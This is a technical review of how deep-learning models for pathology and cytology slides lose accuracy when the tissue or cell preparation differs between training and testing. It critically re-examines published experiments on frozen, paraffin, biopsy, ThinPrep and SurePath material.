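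Lowering the magnification did not work for predicting mutations. Coudray and colleagues trained a second network to predict which genes were mutated in adenocarcinomas. For *EGFR*, a gene that several lung cancer drugs target, the AUC on archive slides was 0.83 at 20×, but at 5× the network did no better than guessing. It must have relied on fine detail, which is lost at 5× along with the differences in preparation.

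On 63 paraffin slides from the hospital, the *EGFR* network's AUC was 0.69, but the labels also differed from the archive's. The archive's mutations came from DNA sequencing, while for 41 of the hospital slides the only evidence was an antibody stain that detects just the two most common *EGFR* mutations and misses some cases. On the other 22 slides, the AUC was 0.75. Coudray and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between the archive's 0.83 and this 0.75 to freezing versus paraffin, but 22 slides are too few to support that. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.97, which is higher than the AUC on the archive.

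Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate diagnosis of colorectal cancer based on histopathology images using artificial intelligence*, tested the opposite direction, from paraffin to frozen sections. They trained a model on 559 paraffin slides, all from one hospital in Changsha, China, and tested it on both the frozen and the paraffin slides in the American archive. This design isolates the effect of preparation better than Coudray's, because the results on the archive's paraffin slides show how much accuracy the model loses from the change of source alone.

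| Test slides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraffin, Changsha hospital | 98.8% | 99.5% | 0.992 |
| Paraffin, archive | 98.0% | 100% | 0.990 |
| Frozen, archive | 94.0% | 88.1% | 0.911 |

The archive's paraffin set contained only five slides without cancer, so the drop in AUC from 0.990 on paraffin sections to 0.911 on frozen sections is not decisive. If the model had misclassified one of those five, specificity would have been 80% and the AUC about 0.89, below the frozen figure. The reported AUCs are also unusual because each is exactly the average of the sensitivity and specificity beside it. An AUC calculated this way reflects a single yes-or-no cut-off rather than the model's full ranking of slides, so a badly placed cut-off would lower it.

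Sensitivity is the safer comparison because the archive has hundreds of cancers of each preparation. It fell by about one percentage point when the source changed and by about four more when the preparation changed from paraffin to frozen, which tripled the share of cancers missed from 2% to 6%. With that many slides, chance is unlikely to explain the drop. However, the model's sensitivity was 92.9% on paraffin slides from one of the Chinese hospitals, in Nanjing, so a change of hospital can sometimes reduce sensitivity more than freezing did here. Specificity was lower on frozen slides than on any of the paraffin sets. Because sensitivity and specificity both fell, the model must have been worse at telling cancer from normal tissue on frozen slides, and a shifted cut-off can't fully explain the results.

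Coudray's model was trained on frozen sections and lost accuracy on paraffin sections, and Wang's model lost accuracy in the reverse direction. If frozen slides were simply harder for any model, Coudray's should have improved on paraffin. But the two experiments used different organs and tasks, so a proper comparison needs to test both directions in one experiment.

### Testing both directions

In *Deep learning can predict microsatellite instability directly from histology in gastrointestinal cancer*, Kather, Pearson and colleagues (2019) trained separate models on frozen and paraffin slides of colorectal cancer. Microsatellite instability is a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. About 15% of stomach and colorectal cancers have it, and these cancers often respond well to immunotherapy. Laboratories normally detect it with a genetic test or an antibody stain, so the models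 were trained to identify something that pathologists don't routinely diagnose from H&E slides.

On held-out patients, the frozen model had an AUC of 0.84 on frozen slides (95% interval 0.73–0.91) and the paraffin model had 0.77 on paraffin slides (0.62–0.87). The intervals overlap too much to conclude that frozen slides are better for this task. The paraffin model also scored 0.84 on paraffin slides from 378 German patients, so paraffin slides can yield an AUC above 0.77. There was no sign that the roughness of frozen tissue reduced the model's accuracy.

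Kather and colleagues then tested both models on paraffin slides, and the model trained on paraffin slides did better. Judging by its score on frozen slides, the model trained on those wasn't obviously the weaker of the two, so the more likely reason is the mismatch between its training slides and the test slides. Colour probably doesn't explain the difference, because software had already converted all the images to the same colour scale.

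Jang, Song and Lee (2021) ran the fullest test of both directions in *Generalizability of Deep Learning System for the Pathologic Diagnosis of Various Cancers*. For each of six cancers, they trained one classifier on the archive's frozen sections and another on its paraffin sections to sort tiles into tumour and normal tissue. They set aside a tenth of the patients for testing and ran each classifier on both preparations. The table gives the AUCs.

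| Cancer | Trained and tested on frozen | Trained on paraffin, tested on frozen | Trained and tested on paraffin | Trained on frozen, tested on paraffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 0.999 | 0.955 | 0.982 | 0.812 |
| Lung | 0.992 | 0.915 | 0.989 | 0.933 |
| Colorectal | 0.996 | 0.941 | 0.999 | 0.781 |
| Stomach | 0.990 | 0.895 | 0.994 | 0.887 |
| Bile duct | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.996 | 0.477 |
| Liver | 0.999 | 0.613 | 0.991 | 0.622 |

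The classifier trained on the matching preparation scored higher in all 12 comparisons. The matched scores were nearly equal for frozen and paraffin sections, so neither preparation was much harder than the other for this task. Almost all of the drop in score came from the mismatch between the training and test preparations.

Jang and colleagues also tested two of the paraffin classifiers on paraffin slides from a hospital in Seoul, which had a different scanner and patient population. The colorectal classifier's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.993 and the stomach classifier's from 0.994 to 0.991. On frozen slides from the archive used for training, the same classifiers scored 0.941 and 0.895. Changing the preparation therefore lowered AUC by 0.058 for colorectal cancer and 0.099 for stomach cancer, compared with 0.006 and 0.003 for changing the hospital. This is the best evidence in these experiments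 that differences between hospitals don't fully explain the loss on frozen slides. However, it comes from only two cancers and one outside hospital, and the archive combines slides from many institutions, so training may already have made the classifiers less sensitive to differences between hospitals.

A mismatch in preparation could reduce accuracy more than a mismatch in organ. Jang and colleagues tested classifiers on paraffin slides of colorectal cancer. One trained on paraffin slides of bladder cancer reached an AUC of 0.983, while one trained on frozen slides of colorectal cancer reached only 0.781. The pattern was the same for bladder and stomach slides. Results for lung slides were mixed, and bile duct and liver classifiers generally transferred poorly between organs too.

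The labels are the main weakness of the study. A frozen slide in the archive is almost entirely tumour or almost entirely normal, so Jang and colleagues gave every tile the label of its slide. Paraffin slides contain both, so two of the researchers drew around the tumour by hand. A paraffin classifier was therefore trained on tumour and normal tissue from the same slide, with the same staining and thickness, and had to learn to distinguish the tissue itself. A frozen classifier could partly rely on differences between whole slides. This could explain why frozen-trained classifiers did so much worse on paraffin than paraffin-trained ones did on frozen in bladder, colorectal and bile duct cancer. It may also have inflated the scores of frozen-trained classifiers on frozen slides.

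The bile duct score of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, deserves little weight. The bladder classifier scored only 0.439 on the same paraffin slides, while the other five paraffin classifiers scored between 0.90 and 0.996, which suggests that the test set was small or odd. Jang and colleagues also trained at least five versions of each classifier and published results for the "most appropriate" ones without explaining how they chose them. If they chose by test score, the matched figures are a little too high, but that is unlikely to explain gaps as large as 0.2.

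### Which preparation is easier in itself

The fairest way to compare how easy frozen and paraffin sections are to classify is to train a separate model on each, using equal numbers of slides. *Frozen-to-Paraffin* (Gadermayr, Tschuchnig and colleagues, 2020) came close to this, using frozen and paraffin sections from the same 40 thyroid cancer patients at one Austrian hospital. The task was to distinguish the 21 patients labelled with papillary carcinoma from the 19 labelled with follicular carcinoma.

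Because they had so few slides, the researchers used a network already trained on everyday photographs instead of training a deep network themselves. Training on photographs did not favor either preparation. They ran 512 tiles from each slide through the network, grouped similar tiles into clusters, and counted how many of each slide's tiles fell into each cluster. They then trained a simple classifier to use those counts to distinguish the two cancers. They repeated the process on 32 random splits of the patients and with many different settings.

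Paraffin sections gave the best accuracy in nearly all settings, including the highest overall, 91%. (The paper reports 32 out of 36 settings, although the design it describes has only 24.) So for this task, the software also did better on the preparation that people find easier, even with equal training numbers. This is likely to happen with papillary carcinoma, since pathologists recognise it largely by the look of its nuclei, which freezing distorts.

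Some of the advantage could come from section thickness, though. The laboratory cut the frozen sections 5 microns thick and the paraffin sections 2 microns thick, and thicker sections have more overlapping cells. The sample is also small. Each split tested only eight slides per preparation, and repeating the split 32 times doesn't add patients.

Gadermayr and colleagues then tried turning the frozen images into virtual paraffin images. They trained one network to redraw frozen tiles in the style of paraffin and a second to distinguish the redrawn tiles from real paraffin ones. An extra term in the training penalised the first network if a patch of the redrawn tile no longer matched the content of the same patch in the original. Accuracy was higher on the redrawn images than on the original frozen ones in every setting.

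Redrawing can't recover detail that freezing destroyed, so the gain must come from making the remaining information easier to use. Gadermayr and colleagues suspect that redrawing evens out differences between slides. One result that supports this is that the redrawn images gave higher accuracy than the real paraffin sections in one of the simplest settings, with only 16 clusters.

The thyroid result doesn't hold consistently across other tasks. Jang's matched scores show no consistent advantage for paraffin, although they are so close to 1 that an advantage would be hard to detect. In Kather's experiment, frozen slides scored higher, though not reliably. Paraffin probably helps when the diagnosis depends on fine nuclear detail and makes little difference when it depends on larger structures or when the task is easy. Nobody has tested that explanation across tasks with paired slides of equal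 thickness.

### Biopsies and whole organs

Slides processed alike can differ in much the same way when only the shape of the specimen changes. Flannery, Sandler and colleagues (2025), in *Stress testing deep learning models for prostate cancer detection on biopsies*, compared needle biopsies of the prostate with slices of prostates that surgeons had removed whole. The stain, scanner and hospital were the same for both. They trained one network on biopsies from 40 patients and another on surgical slides from 80 others, then tested both on both kinds of slide. During training, software randomly recoloured the tiles to match either kind, so that the networks couldn't use colour to identify the specimen type.

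| Model and test tiles (5× magnification) | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy model on biopsies | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Biopsy model on surgical slides | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Surgical model on surgical slides | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Surgical model on biopsies | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The biopsy model missed half the cancer on surgical slides, while the surgical model flagged most of the benign tissue on biopsies. A misplaced cut-off produces opposite errors like these. It may account for much of the surgical model's error, because that model's AUC on whole slides was only slightly lower on biopsies (0.62) than on surgical slides (0.66). It can't account for the biopsy model's errors, because that model's AUC fell from 0.70 on biopsies to 0.48 on surgical slides.

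F1 depends on sensitivity, specificity and the share of tiles that contain cancer. The biopsy model's figures imply that about 84% of the biopsy tiles had cancer, but the surgical model's figures imply about 32% for the same tiles. Because these shares conflict, the sensitivities and specificities are a better guide to the size of the effect than the F1 scores.

Pathologists who reviewed the mistakes judged that the models' errors depended on gland size. A biopsy needle is about a millimetre wide, so large glands rarely fit inside a biopsy. The biopsy model mistook large cancerous glands for benign ones. On biopsies, the surgical model tended to flag any gland with a visible opening and miss small, closed ones. Flannery and colleagues didn't measure the glands to confirm this. The advantage of training on biopsies held up on slides from a separate clinical trial, where pathologists who didn't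 know which model was which preferred the biopsy model's output on 77% of the slides.

Training on both kinds of slide together didn't solve the problem. The combined model matched the surgical model on surgical slides, but its specificity on biopsies was 0.41, compared with 0.68 for the model trained on biopsies alone. Surgical patients outnumbered biopsy patients two to one, and each surgical slide holds far more tissue than a biopsy slide. This is the result the theory predicts when a single rule is fitted to both kinds of slide and most of the training data comes from one of them.

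A performance gap between specimen types in one organ doesn't imply a gap in another. *A deep learning model for the classification of indeterminate lung carcinoma* describes a model trained only on lung biopsies taken through the airways. Its AUCs for three types of lung cancer were 0.964, 0.968 and 0.995 on biopsies, and 0.975, 0.974 and 0.996 on surgical slides from the same hospital. They were just as high on surgical slides from a second hospital. The lung model gave one answer per slide, so finding a few recognisable areas of tumour may have been enough, whereas the prostate models had to judge every tile. AUC also doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off, so it wouldn't show whether the cut-off had shifted.

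### What a crossed design can and cannot separate

A crossed design trains on each preparation and tests on each, which gives four scores. Writing FP for the score of a model trained on frozen and tested on paraffin, and so on, the average cost of a mismatch is

½ [(FF + PP) − (FP + PF)]

If frozen slides are harder for every model, FF and PF both fall and the difference cancels out. If the paraffin model had more training slides, PP and PF both rise and that difference cancels out too. For Jang's classifiers, the AUC lost to mismatched preparation is 0.07 for lung, 0.10 for stomach, 0.11 for bladder, 0.14 for colorectal, 0.31 for bile duct and 0.38 for liver. The cancellation is only approximate, because AUC can't go above 1 and the matched scores are already close to that limit.

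Tests in one direction can't show how much of the lost accuracy is due to harder slides and how much to unfamiliar ones. Wang's frozen slides were unfamiliar to the model, but they might also have been harder to read. Coudray's result is easier to interpret on this point, because the model lost accuracy on the preparation that is normally easier to read.

A crossed design cannot separate the effect of a preparation from the effects of anything that accompanies it in both training and testing. Jang's frozen and paraffin slides, for example, had different kinds of labels, and the archive's normal tissue is mostly frozen. Similarly, if a laboratory always cuts frozen sections thicker, the design will count the effect of thickness as an effect of freezing. This may not matter to a hospital choosing a model, since its own frozen sections will be thicker too. But anyone trying to fix the problem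 needs to know which factor is responsible, because recolouring images, cutting thinner sections and relabelling slides address different causes.

These experiments are also old, which limits how far their results apply to current models. Coudray, Kather, Wang and Jang all used networks trained on everyday photographs or a single set of slides, not foundation models. Flannery and colleagues think large-scale pretraining could help but are unsure whether it would be enough. In the surgical trial of CRISP, Virchow2 raised many more false alarms than the version that Zhao and colleagues had adapted to frozen sections, which suggests that general pretraining alone isn't enough.

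A cleaner experiment would need few new slides. A laboratory could split each tumour, freeze one half and embed the other in paraffin, cut both at the same thickness, scan them on one machine and have the same people outline the cancer on both. Training a model on each preparation and testing it on both would show how much the preparation alone reduces accuracy, and repeating the test at a second hospital would show whether the reduction is similar there. Gadermayr and colleagues had paired sections from 40 patients, but they did not train a classifier on one preparation and test it on the other.

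## Experiments on cell samples: ThinPrep, SurePath and conventional smears

Researchers can easily divide a tube of loose cells into equal portions and prepare them in two ways, which avoids many of the confounders in the tissue experiments. Several cytology experiments have done this, but the largest losses of accuracy come from one that did not split its samples. In *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Models for Automated Cross-Preparation Diagnosis*, a team at Brown University trained models on another group's SurePath images and tested them on ThinPrep images from a local hospital.

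### From SurePath to ThinPrep

The Brown team trained eight models on a public collection of 963 SurePath photographs, each showing many cells and labelled as normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion or squamous cell carcinoma. Five of the models were standard networks already trained on millions of other labelled images, and a sixth, the ensemble, took a majority vote of those five. The team built the other two, both tiny, from scratch, and one of them worked on a compressed version of each image.

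ResNet101, one of the standard networks, was the most accurate network on ThinPrep images. It classified 94.5% of the SurePath test images correctly but only 61.8% of the ThinPrep images using the same four classes, a loss of 32.7 points. Its ThinPrep accuracy was 88.2% when the team reduced the four classes to two by merging normal with low-grade and high-grade with carcinoma. The 6.3-point gap between this figure and the SurePath result understates the loss because the two-class task is easier.

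Merging classes can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so ResNet101's two-class accuracy on SurePath must have been between 94.5% and 100%, and its two-class loss between 6.3 and 11.8 points. The rest of the four-class loss came from confusing neighbouring classes, as the models called too many ThinPrep images normal or high-grade and too few low-grade or carcinoma. Two-class scoring doesn't count reading a low-grade lesion as normal as an error, though this mistake matters in screening.

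The table gives the results for all eight models, with the number of correct ThinPrep images in brackets. Deep CORAL is a method for adapting a model to new images.

| Model | SurePath, four classes | ThinPrep, two classes | ThinPrep, two classes, with Deep CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 93.9% | 60.3% (41) | 66.2% (45) |
| Small network with compression | 96.5% | 58.8% (40) | 60.3% (41) |
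| ResNet50 | 99.2% | 83.8% (57) | 89.7% (61) |
| DenseNet121 | 96.5% | 75.0% (51) | 83.8% (57) |
| ResNet101 | 94.5% | 88.2% (60) | 92.6% (63) |
| ResNet152 | 90.7% | 85.3% (58) | 86.8% (59) |
| EfficientNetB0 | 83.1% | 77.9% (53) | 80.9% (55) |
| Ensemble | 99.0% | 82.4% (56) | 85.3% (58) |

The small networks did about as well as the large ones on SurePath images, so those scores did not reveal how much worse the small networks would do on ThinPrep. There they scored 58.8% and 60.3%, only two or three images better than the 55.9% they would have scored by answering "high-grade or worse" every time. The small networks were trained only on SurePath images, while the larger ones started with features learned from a huge variety of pictures, which is probably why the larger ones held up better.

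Unlike the small networks, the large ones ranked the ThinPrep images well, but their cut-off was too low, as in the single cut-off example from the theory. The ensemble, with an AUC of 0.975, missed none of the high-grade images but wrongly flagged 40% of the others. DenseNet121, with an AUC of 0.928, missed 3% and wrongly flagged 53%. A higher cut-off would probably have removed many of these false alarms while missing few additional high-grade images. It would not have made the small networks accurate, because their AUCs were only about 0.6.

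### Sixty-eight images

The paper reports a ThinPrep test set of 230 images, but its percentages fit 68. ResNet101's results of 88.24% and 92.65% equal 60 and 63 out of 68, and no whole number out of 230 gives 92.65%. ResNet101 wrongly flagged 16.67% of the lower-grade images and missed 7.89% of the higher-grade ones, which is 5 of 30 and 3 of 38, and these groups also add up to 68 images. The team had collected 68 photographs and then classified 230 segments of them, so it may have scored the photographs instead of the segments.

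With 68 images, the 95% confidence interval around 61.8% runs from 50% to 72%. Even the top of that range is more than 20 points below the SurePath score, so an unlucky choice of test images can't explain the four-class loss.

Chance variation between training runs is a bigger concern. When the team trained each network five times, ResNet101's accuracy on SurePath ranged from 41.7% to 96.8% and averaged 64.8%. The 94.5% in the table therefore came from a good run, and the ranking of the large networks could easily change in another. The small network with compression was much more consistent, scoring between 93.3% and 96.5% on SurePath across the five runs, so a bad run is a less likely explanation for its fall to 58.8% on an easier two-class task.

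The SurePath scores are probably too high as well. To even out the classes, the team added rotated and flipped copies of images from the three rarer classes, bringing the total to 2,452 images. According to the paper, the team split the images into training and test sets only after adding these copies. Carcinoma went from 74 images to 613, or about eight versions of each. Because 65% of all images went into training, the chance that a carcinoma test image had no other version in the training set is under one in a thousand. A model could score well on such test images by memorizing their training versions, which would not help it classify ThinPrep images.

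*BMT* gives some idea of how much this matters. The same group later trained ResNet50 on ThinPrep images and tested it on other ThinPrep images, this time adding altered copies only after the split. It got 74.2% right with three classes, compared with 99.2% on SurePath with four classes in the earlier experiment. In both tests, the training and test images came from the same preparation method, so mismatch can't explain the 25-point difference. Some of ResNet101's 33-point loss may likewise come from inflated SurePath scores, or from ThinPrep images that were hard for any model.

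This comparison is rough. The ThinPrep model had only 360 original training images, and *BMT* mentions a later model with over 90% accuracy. But the collection has up to five images per slide and the group split it at random, so the 74.2% may be somewhat too high.

### What Deep CORAL did

Deep CORAL tries to make a network's features behave alike on two kinds of image. Suppose a layer of the network describes each image with *d* numbers. Their covariance matrix is a *d* by *d* table of how much each number varies from image to image and how strongly each pair varies together. The CORAL loss measures how far apart the two tables are:

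*l*_CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4*d*²

C_S is the table for the source images (SurePath) and C_T is the table for the target images (ThinPrep). The double bars mean subtracting one table from the other, squaring every entry and adding up the results. In an invented example, two features, nuclear size and nuclear darkness, each have a variance of 1 in both preparations. Their covariance is 0.8 in SurePath and 0.2 in ThinPrep, so the tables differ by 0.6 in two entries. The squares add up to 0.72, and dividing by 16 gives a loss of 0.045.

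Training then minimises the ordinary classification error on SurePath plus λ times the CORAL loss, where λ sets the weight given to alignment. The ThinPrep images need no diagnoses. The classification term is essential because, without it, a network could bring the CORAL loss to zero by producing the same useless features for every image.

CORAL does not directly measure a shift in the average, because calculating a covariance subtracts the average first. If every measurement is one unit higher in one preparation, as in the cut-off example, the two covariance tables are identical. The CORAL loss on that measurement is therefore zero, and the cut-off stays in the wrong place. In a deep network, a shift in one layer can change the spread in the next, so the method may still detect some of the shift.

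With Deep CORAL, each of the eight models classified between one and six more images correctly. ResNet101 gained three, with one fewer false alarm and two fewer missed lesions, which is too few to judge the method by. If three answers had changed at random, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, all three would have helped one time in eight. Luck alone is less likely because every model improved, but the results are not independent, since all eight models were tested on the same 68 images and the ensemble combines five of the others. The small network with compression classified one more image correctly, but its AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.530.

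The team also used the ThinPrep test images, without their diagnoses, as the target for alignment. The gains therefore apply to a laboratory that retrains its model on the slides it is about to read, and they could be smaller on slides that arrive later. The team tuned λ separately for each network, and with only 68 images, even a little tuning on test accuracy would be enough to classify three more of them correctly.

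*BMT* summarises these results by reporting accuracies "as low as 60.29%" on ThinPrep even with adaptation. That figure is correct, but it comes from the weakest of the eight models. With adaptation, the median was about 85% and the best was 92.65%. *BMT* also reports this two-class score alongside the four-class SurePath results. Like the original abstract, it says every model scored above 90% on SurePath, but EfficientNetB0 scored 83.1%.

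Because both comparisons set results on four classes against results on two, *BMT* does not show that changing the preparation lowers accuracy by 30 points whatever is done to correct for it. For the same reason, the ResNet101 results alone do not show that adaptation reduces the loss to 2 points.

### What changed besides the preparation

The SurePath and ThinPrep images came from different laboratories, with different staining and cameras. The Brown team matched the stated magnification and image size, but some SurePath images still appeared to have a different magnification. Staining varied even within the SurePath collection. Cell density also differed, partly because of the preparation itself.

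The labels may matter as much as any of these. The team noticed errors in the SurePath diagnoses but did not correct them. A model that learned those errors would score lower when judged against the Rhode Island pathologists' diagnoses, even on identical slides. The ThinPrep slides came from a teaching collection, and teachers tend to keep clear examples, which could have raised the score.

SurePath slides from the team's own hospital would have shown how much of the loss came from changing laboratories, but the team had none. It also didn't train on ThinPrep and test on SurePath. The experiment is good evidence that a model can fail badly on slides from elsewhere with a different preparation, but weak evidence of how much the preparation contributes to that failure.

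### The same cells, prepared in different ways

The experiments at Nagoya University remove most of these confounders. Maruyama and colleagues split samples of four cell lines, prepared one half of each with SurePath and the other in a cytocentrifuge, and photographed both at the same magnification. They trained YOLOv5, a network that finds and labels objects in an image. For each cell line and preparation, they used 900 cells for training, 540 for choosing between training runs and 551 for testing.

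The matched results use equal numbers for each preparation, so they show which one is easier for the network. A detector trained on all four cell lines found and correctly named 91.5% of cells on cytocentrifuge slides, but 67.7% on SurePath slides.

| Cell line | Cytocentrifuge, matched | SurePath, matched |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 79.9% | 53.4% |
| Cervical cancer | 91.8% | 61.3% |
| Mesothelioma | 95.3% | 67.9% |
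| Oesophageal cancer | 99.1% | 88.2% |

Most of the SurePath failures were missed cells. Out of 2,204 cells, the detector missed 596 and misclassified 116, compared with 179 and 8 on the cytocentrifuge slides. Maruyama and colleagues suggest that the cytocentrifuge slides gave the network more varied and more distinctive cells to learn from. The detector also discarded detections with a confidence below 0.25. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the missing SurePath cells, but with more false detections.

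The paper also reports how detectors trained on a single cell line performed on mismatched preparations. Those trained on cytocentrifuge slides found 1.5–20.8% fewer cells on SurePath slides, depending on the cell line. Those trained on SurePath slides found 13.8–14.7% fewer on cytocentrifuge slides. This second result is hard to explain except by unfamiliarity, because cytocentrifuge slides were the easier kind for models trained on them. Coudray's lung model similarly lost accuracy on paraffin sections, even though they were clearer.

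The losses were worst for the lung and cervical lines, whose appearance changed most. The lung cells had large, thin, pale cytoplasm with ragged edges on cytocentrifuge slides but were small and rounded in SurePath. Maruyama and colleagues cite *Characterizing the Effect of Processing Technique and Solution Type on Cytomorphology* (Ikeda, Oboshi and colleagues, 2022), which reports that the cytoplasm was 63–75% smaller in liquid-based preparations. If that refers to area, a 70% reduction leaves a little over half the original diameter.

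The training and test images for each preparation came from the same slide, so only the mismatched tests involved a change of slide. Ordinary variation between slides, such as a slightly darker stain, therefore adds to the apparent effect of preparation. Cultured cells are also far more uniform than those in a patient's sample, and the researchers left out cells that were out of focus, degenerating or dividing.

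*Relationship between a deep learning model and liquid-based cytological processing techniques* (2023) trained models on ThinPrep or SurePath samples and tested each model on both. Detection and classification were good when the training and test preparations matched and significantly worse when they didn't (*P* < 0.01). The ThinPrep-trained model was more accurate, so ThinPrep may not be the harder preparation for a network to learn. A model trained on both preparations was highly accurate, though slightly less so than the matched models. The study is better evidence than the Brown experiment that the difference between the two commercial systems is enough to reduce accuracy.

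The preservative can also affect detection rates. In an earlier experiment that Maruyama and colleagues cite, several of the same researchers treated the same cells with five different preservative solutions and gave them all a Papanicolaou stain. They trained one YOLOv5 detector on cells from each solution and a sixth on cells from all five. Detection rates differed by about 25% between specimens for the same detector, and by about 20% between detectors for the same specimen.

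The 20% figure is more useful here because it compares detectors on the same cells, whereas the 25% also reflects how easy each specimen was to read. Since the sixth detector varied little from one solution to another, the others probably performed poorly because the specimens were unfamiliar, not because some solutions had destroyed the information. Even a laboratory that changes only its preservative would be wise to retest its model.

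### A system that reads both

Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography*, found that their system's AUCs for detecting cervical lesions were about the same on SurePath and ThinPrep slides from women of similar ages. The system combines a microscope that photographs each slide at 40 depths with software that finds every nucleus, classifies the cell around it and counts the abnormal cells. On 1,124 cervical slides from four Japanese centres, AUCs ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 for detecting low-grade lesions or worse, and from 0.89 to 0.97 for high-grade lesions or worse.

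Matching for age was a sensible precaution because young women's samples contain more navicular cells, whose glycogen-rich cytoplasm can look like a low-grade lesion. These cells had caused false alarms at a health screening centre with younger patients until the team put them in a separate class. If the samples for one preparation had come mostly from younger women, the difference in age could have looked like an effect of preparation.

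The different result is most likely due to the training data. Nearly all the training slides came from a Tokyo cancer hospital that used both SurePath and ThinPrep, so the classifier was probably trained on both. The Brown models were trained only on SurePath. Nitta and colleagues therefore tested whether one system can classify slides from two familiar preparations, rather than from an unfamiliar one. The Nagoya model trained on both preparations also performed well on both.

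Imaging at several depths may also have helped, since SurePath samples are thicker and blur more in a single-plane photograph. The Japanese system used the sharpest layer for each nucleus, which removes much of the difference in blur before classification. It then classified a flat image of the cell, so differences in cell size and shape remained.

Errors on individual cells also mattered less in this task. A slide can hold from 10,000 to a million cells, and the system scored it by its total number of abnormal cells, so these errors could partly cancel out. Similar AUCs also don't show that a single cut-off works for both preparations. If the software had counted twice as many abnormal cells on every SurePath slide, the AUCs would be the same, but a laboratory using one cut-off would have flagged more healthy women whose samples were prepared with SurePath. Checking for this would require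 the sensitivity and specificity for each preparation at the same cut-off.

### Conventional smears

None of these experiments trained a model on conventional smears and tested it on liquid-based slides, or the reverse. One reason is that most studies of Pap smear models use a single curated dataset, as *Assessing the efficacy of convolutional neural networks for Pap smear classification* notes. *BMT* describes conventional smears as inadequate for training models to read liquid-based slides because the two look so different, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost.

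A model trained on liquid-based slides could well lose more accuracy on conventional smears than a model moved between ThinPrep and SurePath. Sultana and colleagues note that clumps and debris make conventional smears harder for a network to classify, and a model trained on clean liquid-based slides would rarely have seen either. Going from smears to liquid-based slides might be easier because they have fewer clumps and less debris, but the cells would still differ in size and shape. Depth imaging could help with the clumps, and Nitta and colleagues show that their microscope can scan conventional smears. However, only 4 of the 770 cervical samples from their main hospital were conventional smears, too few to measure the software's accuracy on them.

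## Experiments that change the training mix

Many laboratories have plenty of slides prepared one way and few prepared another. They can add more of the scarce kind, pool slides with other hospitals, train on the plentiful kind first, or give the scarce slides extra weight. The cytology models trained on both ThinPrep and SurePath did well on both, but those experiments didn't vary the amount of each in the training data.

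### Paraffin first, then frozen

During breast cancer surgery, pathologists often check a frozen section of the sentinel lymph node, the first node the cancer would reach. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained networks to find metastases in such sections from Asan Medical Center in Seoul (*Effectiveness of transfer learning for enhancing tumor classification with a convolutional neural*). They had 157 frozen slides for training, as well as 216 paraffin slides of lymph nodes from CAMELYON16, a public collection.

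They compared three starting points: a network with random settings, one trained on everyday photographs, and one trained to spot tumour in the paraffin slides. They then trained each on between 2% and 100% of the frozen slides. The table gives AUCs for whole slides at Asan and at a second Korean hospital, Bundang.

| Share of frozen slides used | Asan, photograph start | Asan, paraffin start | Bundang, photograph start | Bundang, paraffin start |
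|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (3 slides) | 0.739 | 0.814 | 0.592 | 0.689 |
| 4% (6 slides) | 0.724 | 0.874 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 8% (12 slides) | 0.794 | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.695 |
| 20% | 0.847 | 0.867 | 0.723 | 0.763 |
| 40% | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| 100% (157 slides) | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.798 | 0.804 |

At Asan, the model first trained on paraffin slides did about as well with six frozen slides as the model first trained on photographs did with 40% of the frozen slides. Kim and colleagues give that 40% as 50 slides in one place and 62 in another. The six slides still provided about 25,000 labelled tiles, because someone had outlined the tumour on each slide.

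With all 157 slides, the paraffin start no longer helped. The result doesn't seem to depend on the learning rate. Kim and colleagues repeated the tile-level test at several rates. With each start at its best rate, the paraffin start led by 0.026 when the networks trained on 20% of the slides and tied when they trained on all 157. This fits the theory, in which data from another source helps less as a laboratory gathers more of its own.

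The two starts could also have similar AUCs but find very different shares of the tumour tiles. With three frozen slides, the tile-level AUC was 0.825 for the photograph start and 0.843 for the paraffin start. But at the standard cut-off of 0.5, the model that started from photographs found 6% of tumour tiles, while the one that started from paraffin found 48%.

The results at Bundang were lower and less regular. Six slides from Asan were nearly enough for Asan but not for Bundang, where the network first trained on paraffin slides kept improving up to the full 157. With 40% of the slides, the network first trained on photographs was ahead by 0.07. Bundang's scanner produced pixels twice as wide, so some of the loss there is unrelated to the amount of frozen tissue in the training data.

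Kim and colleagues didn't report how the paraffin network did on frozen slides before any frozen training, so we can't tell how much the original mismatch reduced accuracy. They also didn't compare it with a network pretrained on frozen slides from elsewhere. The benefit of pretraining may have come from learning to find metastases in lymph nodes, which is possible with slides of either preparation. This hardly matters for a laboratory with a dozen frozen slides, since the additional slides it can get are paraffin.

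### Pooling slides from several hospitals

In *Development and validation of deep learning classifiers to detect Epstein-Barr virus*, Muti, Heij and colleagues (2021) tried to predict microsatellite instability from stomach cancer slides, using ten groups of patients from seven countries. First they trained and tested a separate model within each group. Then they trained one model on the five largest groups together and tested it on the other five.

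| Test group | Patients with instability | AUC, trained within the group | AUC, trained on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokohama | 22 | 0.540 | 0.723 |
| Augsburg | 16 | 0.788 | 0.758 |
| Siena | 68 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| Cologne | 4 | 0.731 | 0.863 |
| Munich | 34 | 0.748 | 0.793 |

In Yokohama, the model trained on local patients was close to guessing, while the pooled model had an AUC of 0.723 (95% interval 0.676–0.794). The pool was far larger as well as more varied, so variety alone may not explain the difference. The pool contained 182 patients with instability, whereas the Yokohama model learned from two thirds of its patients at a time, or about 15 with instability. Most Yokohama slides also had pen marks around the tumour, which Muti and colleagues suspect harmed the local model. An earlier model trained only on the American archive had already reached 0.69 in Yokohama, so one good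 outside source may provide most of the gain.

Muti and colleagues write that pooling improved performance in every group, but in their own figures it fell slightly in Augsburg and Siena. For detecting Epstein-Barr virus, pooling raised the AUC in three groups and lowered it in Munich from 0.897 to 0.676. Only eight Munich patients had the virus, so that fall could easily be due to chance.

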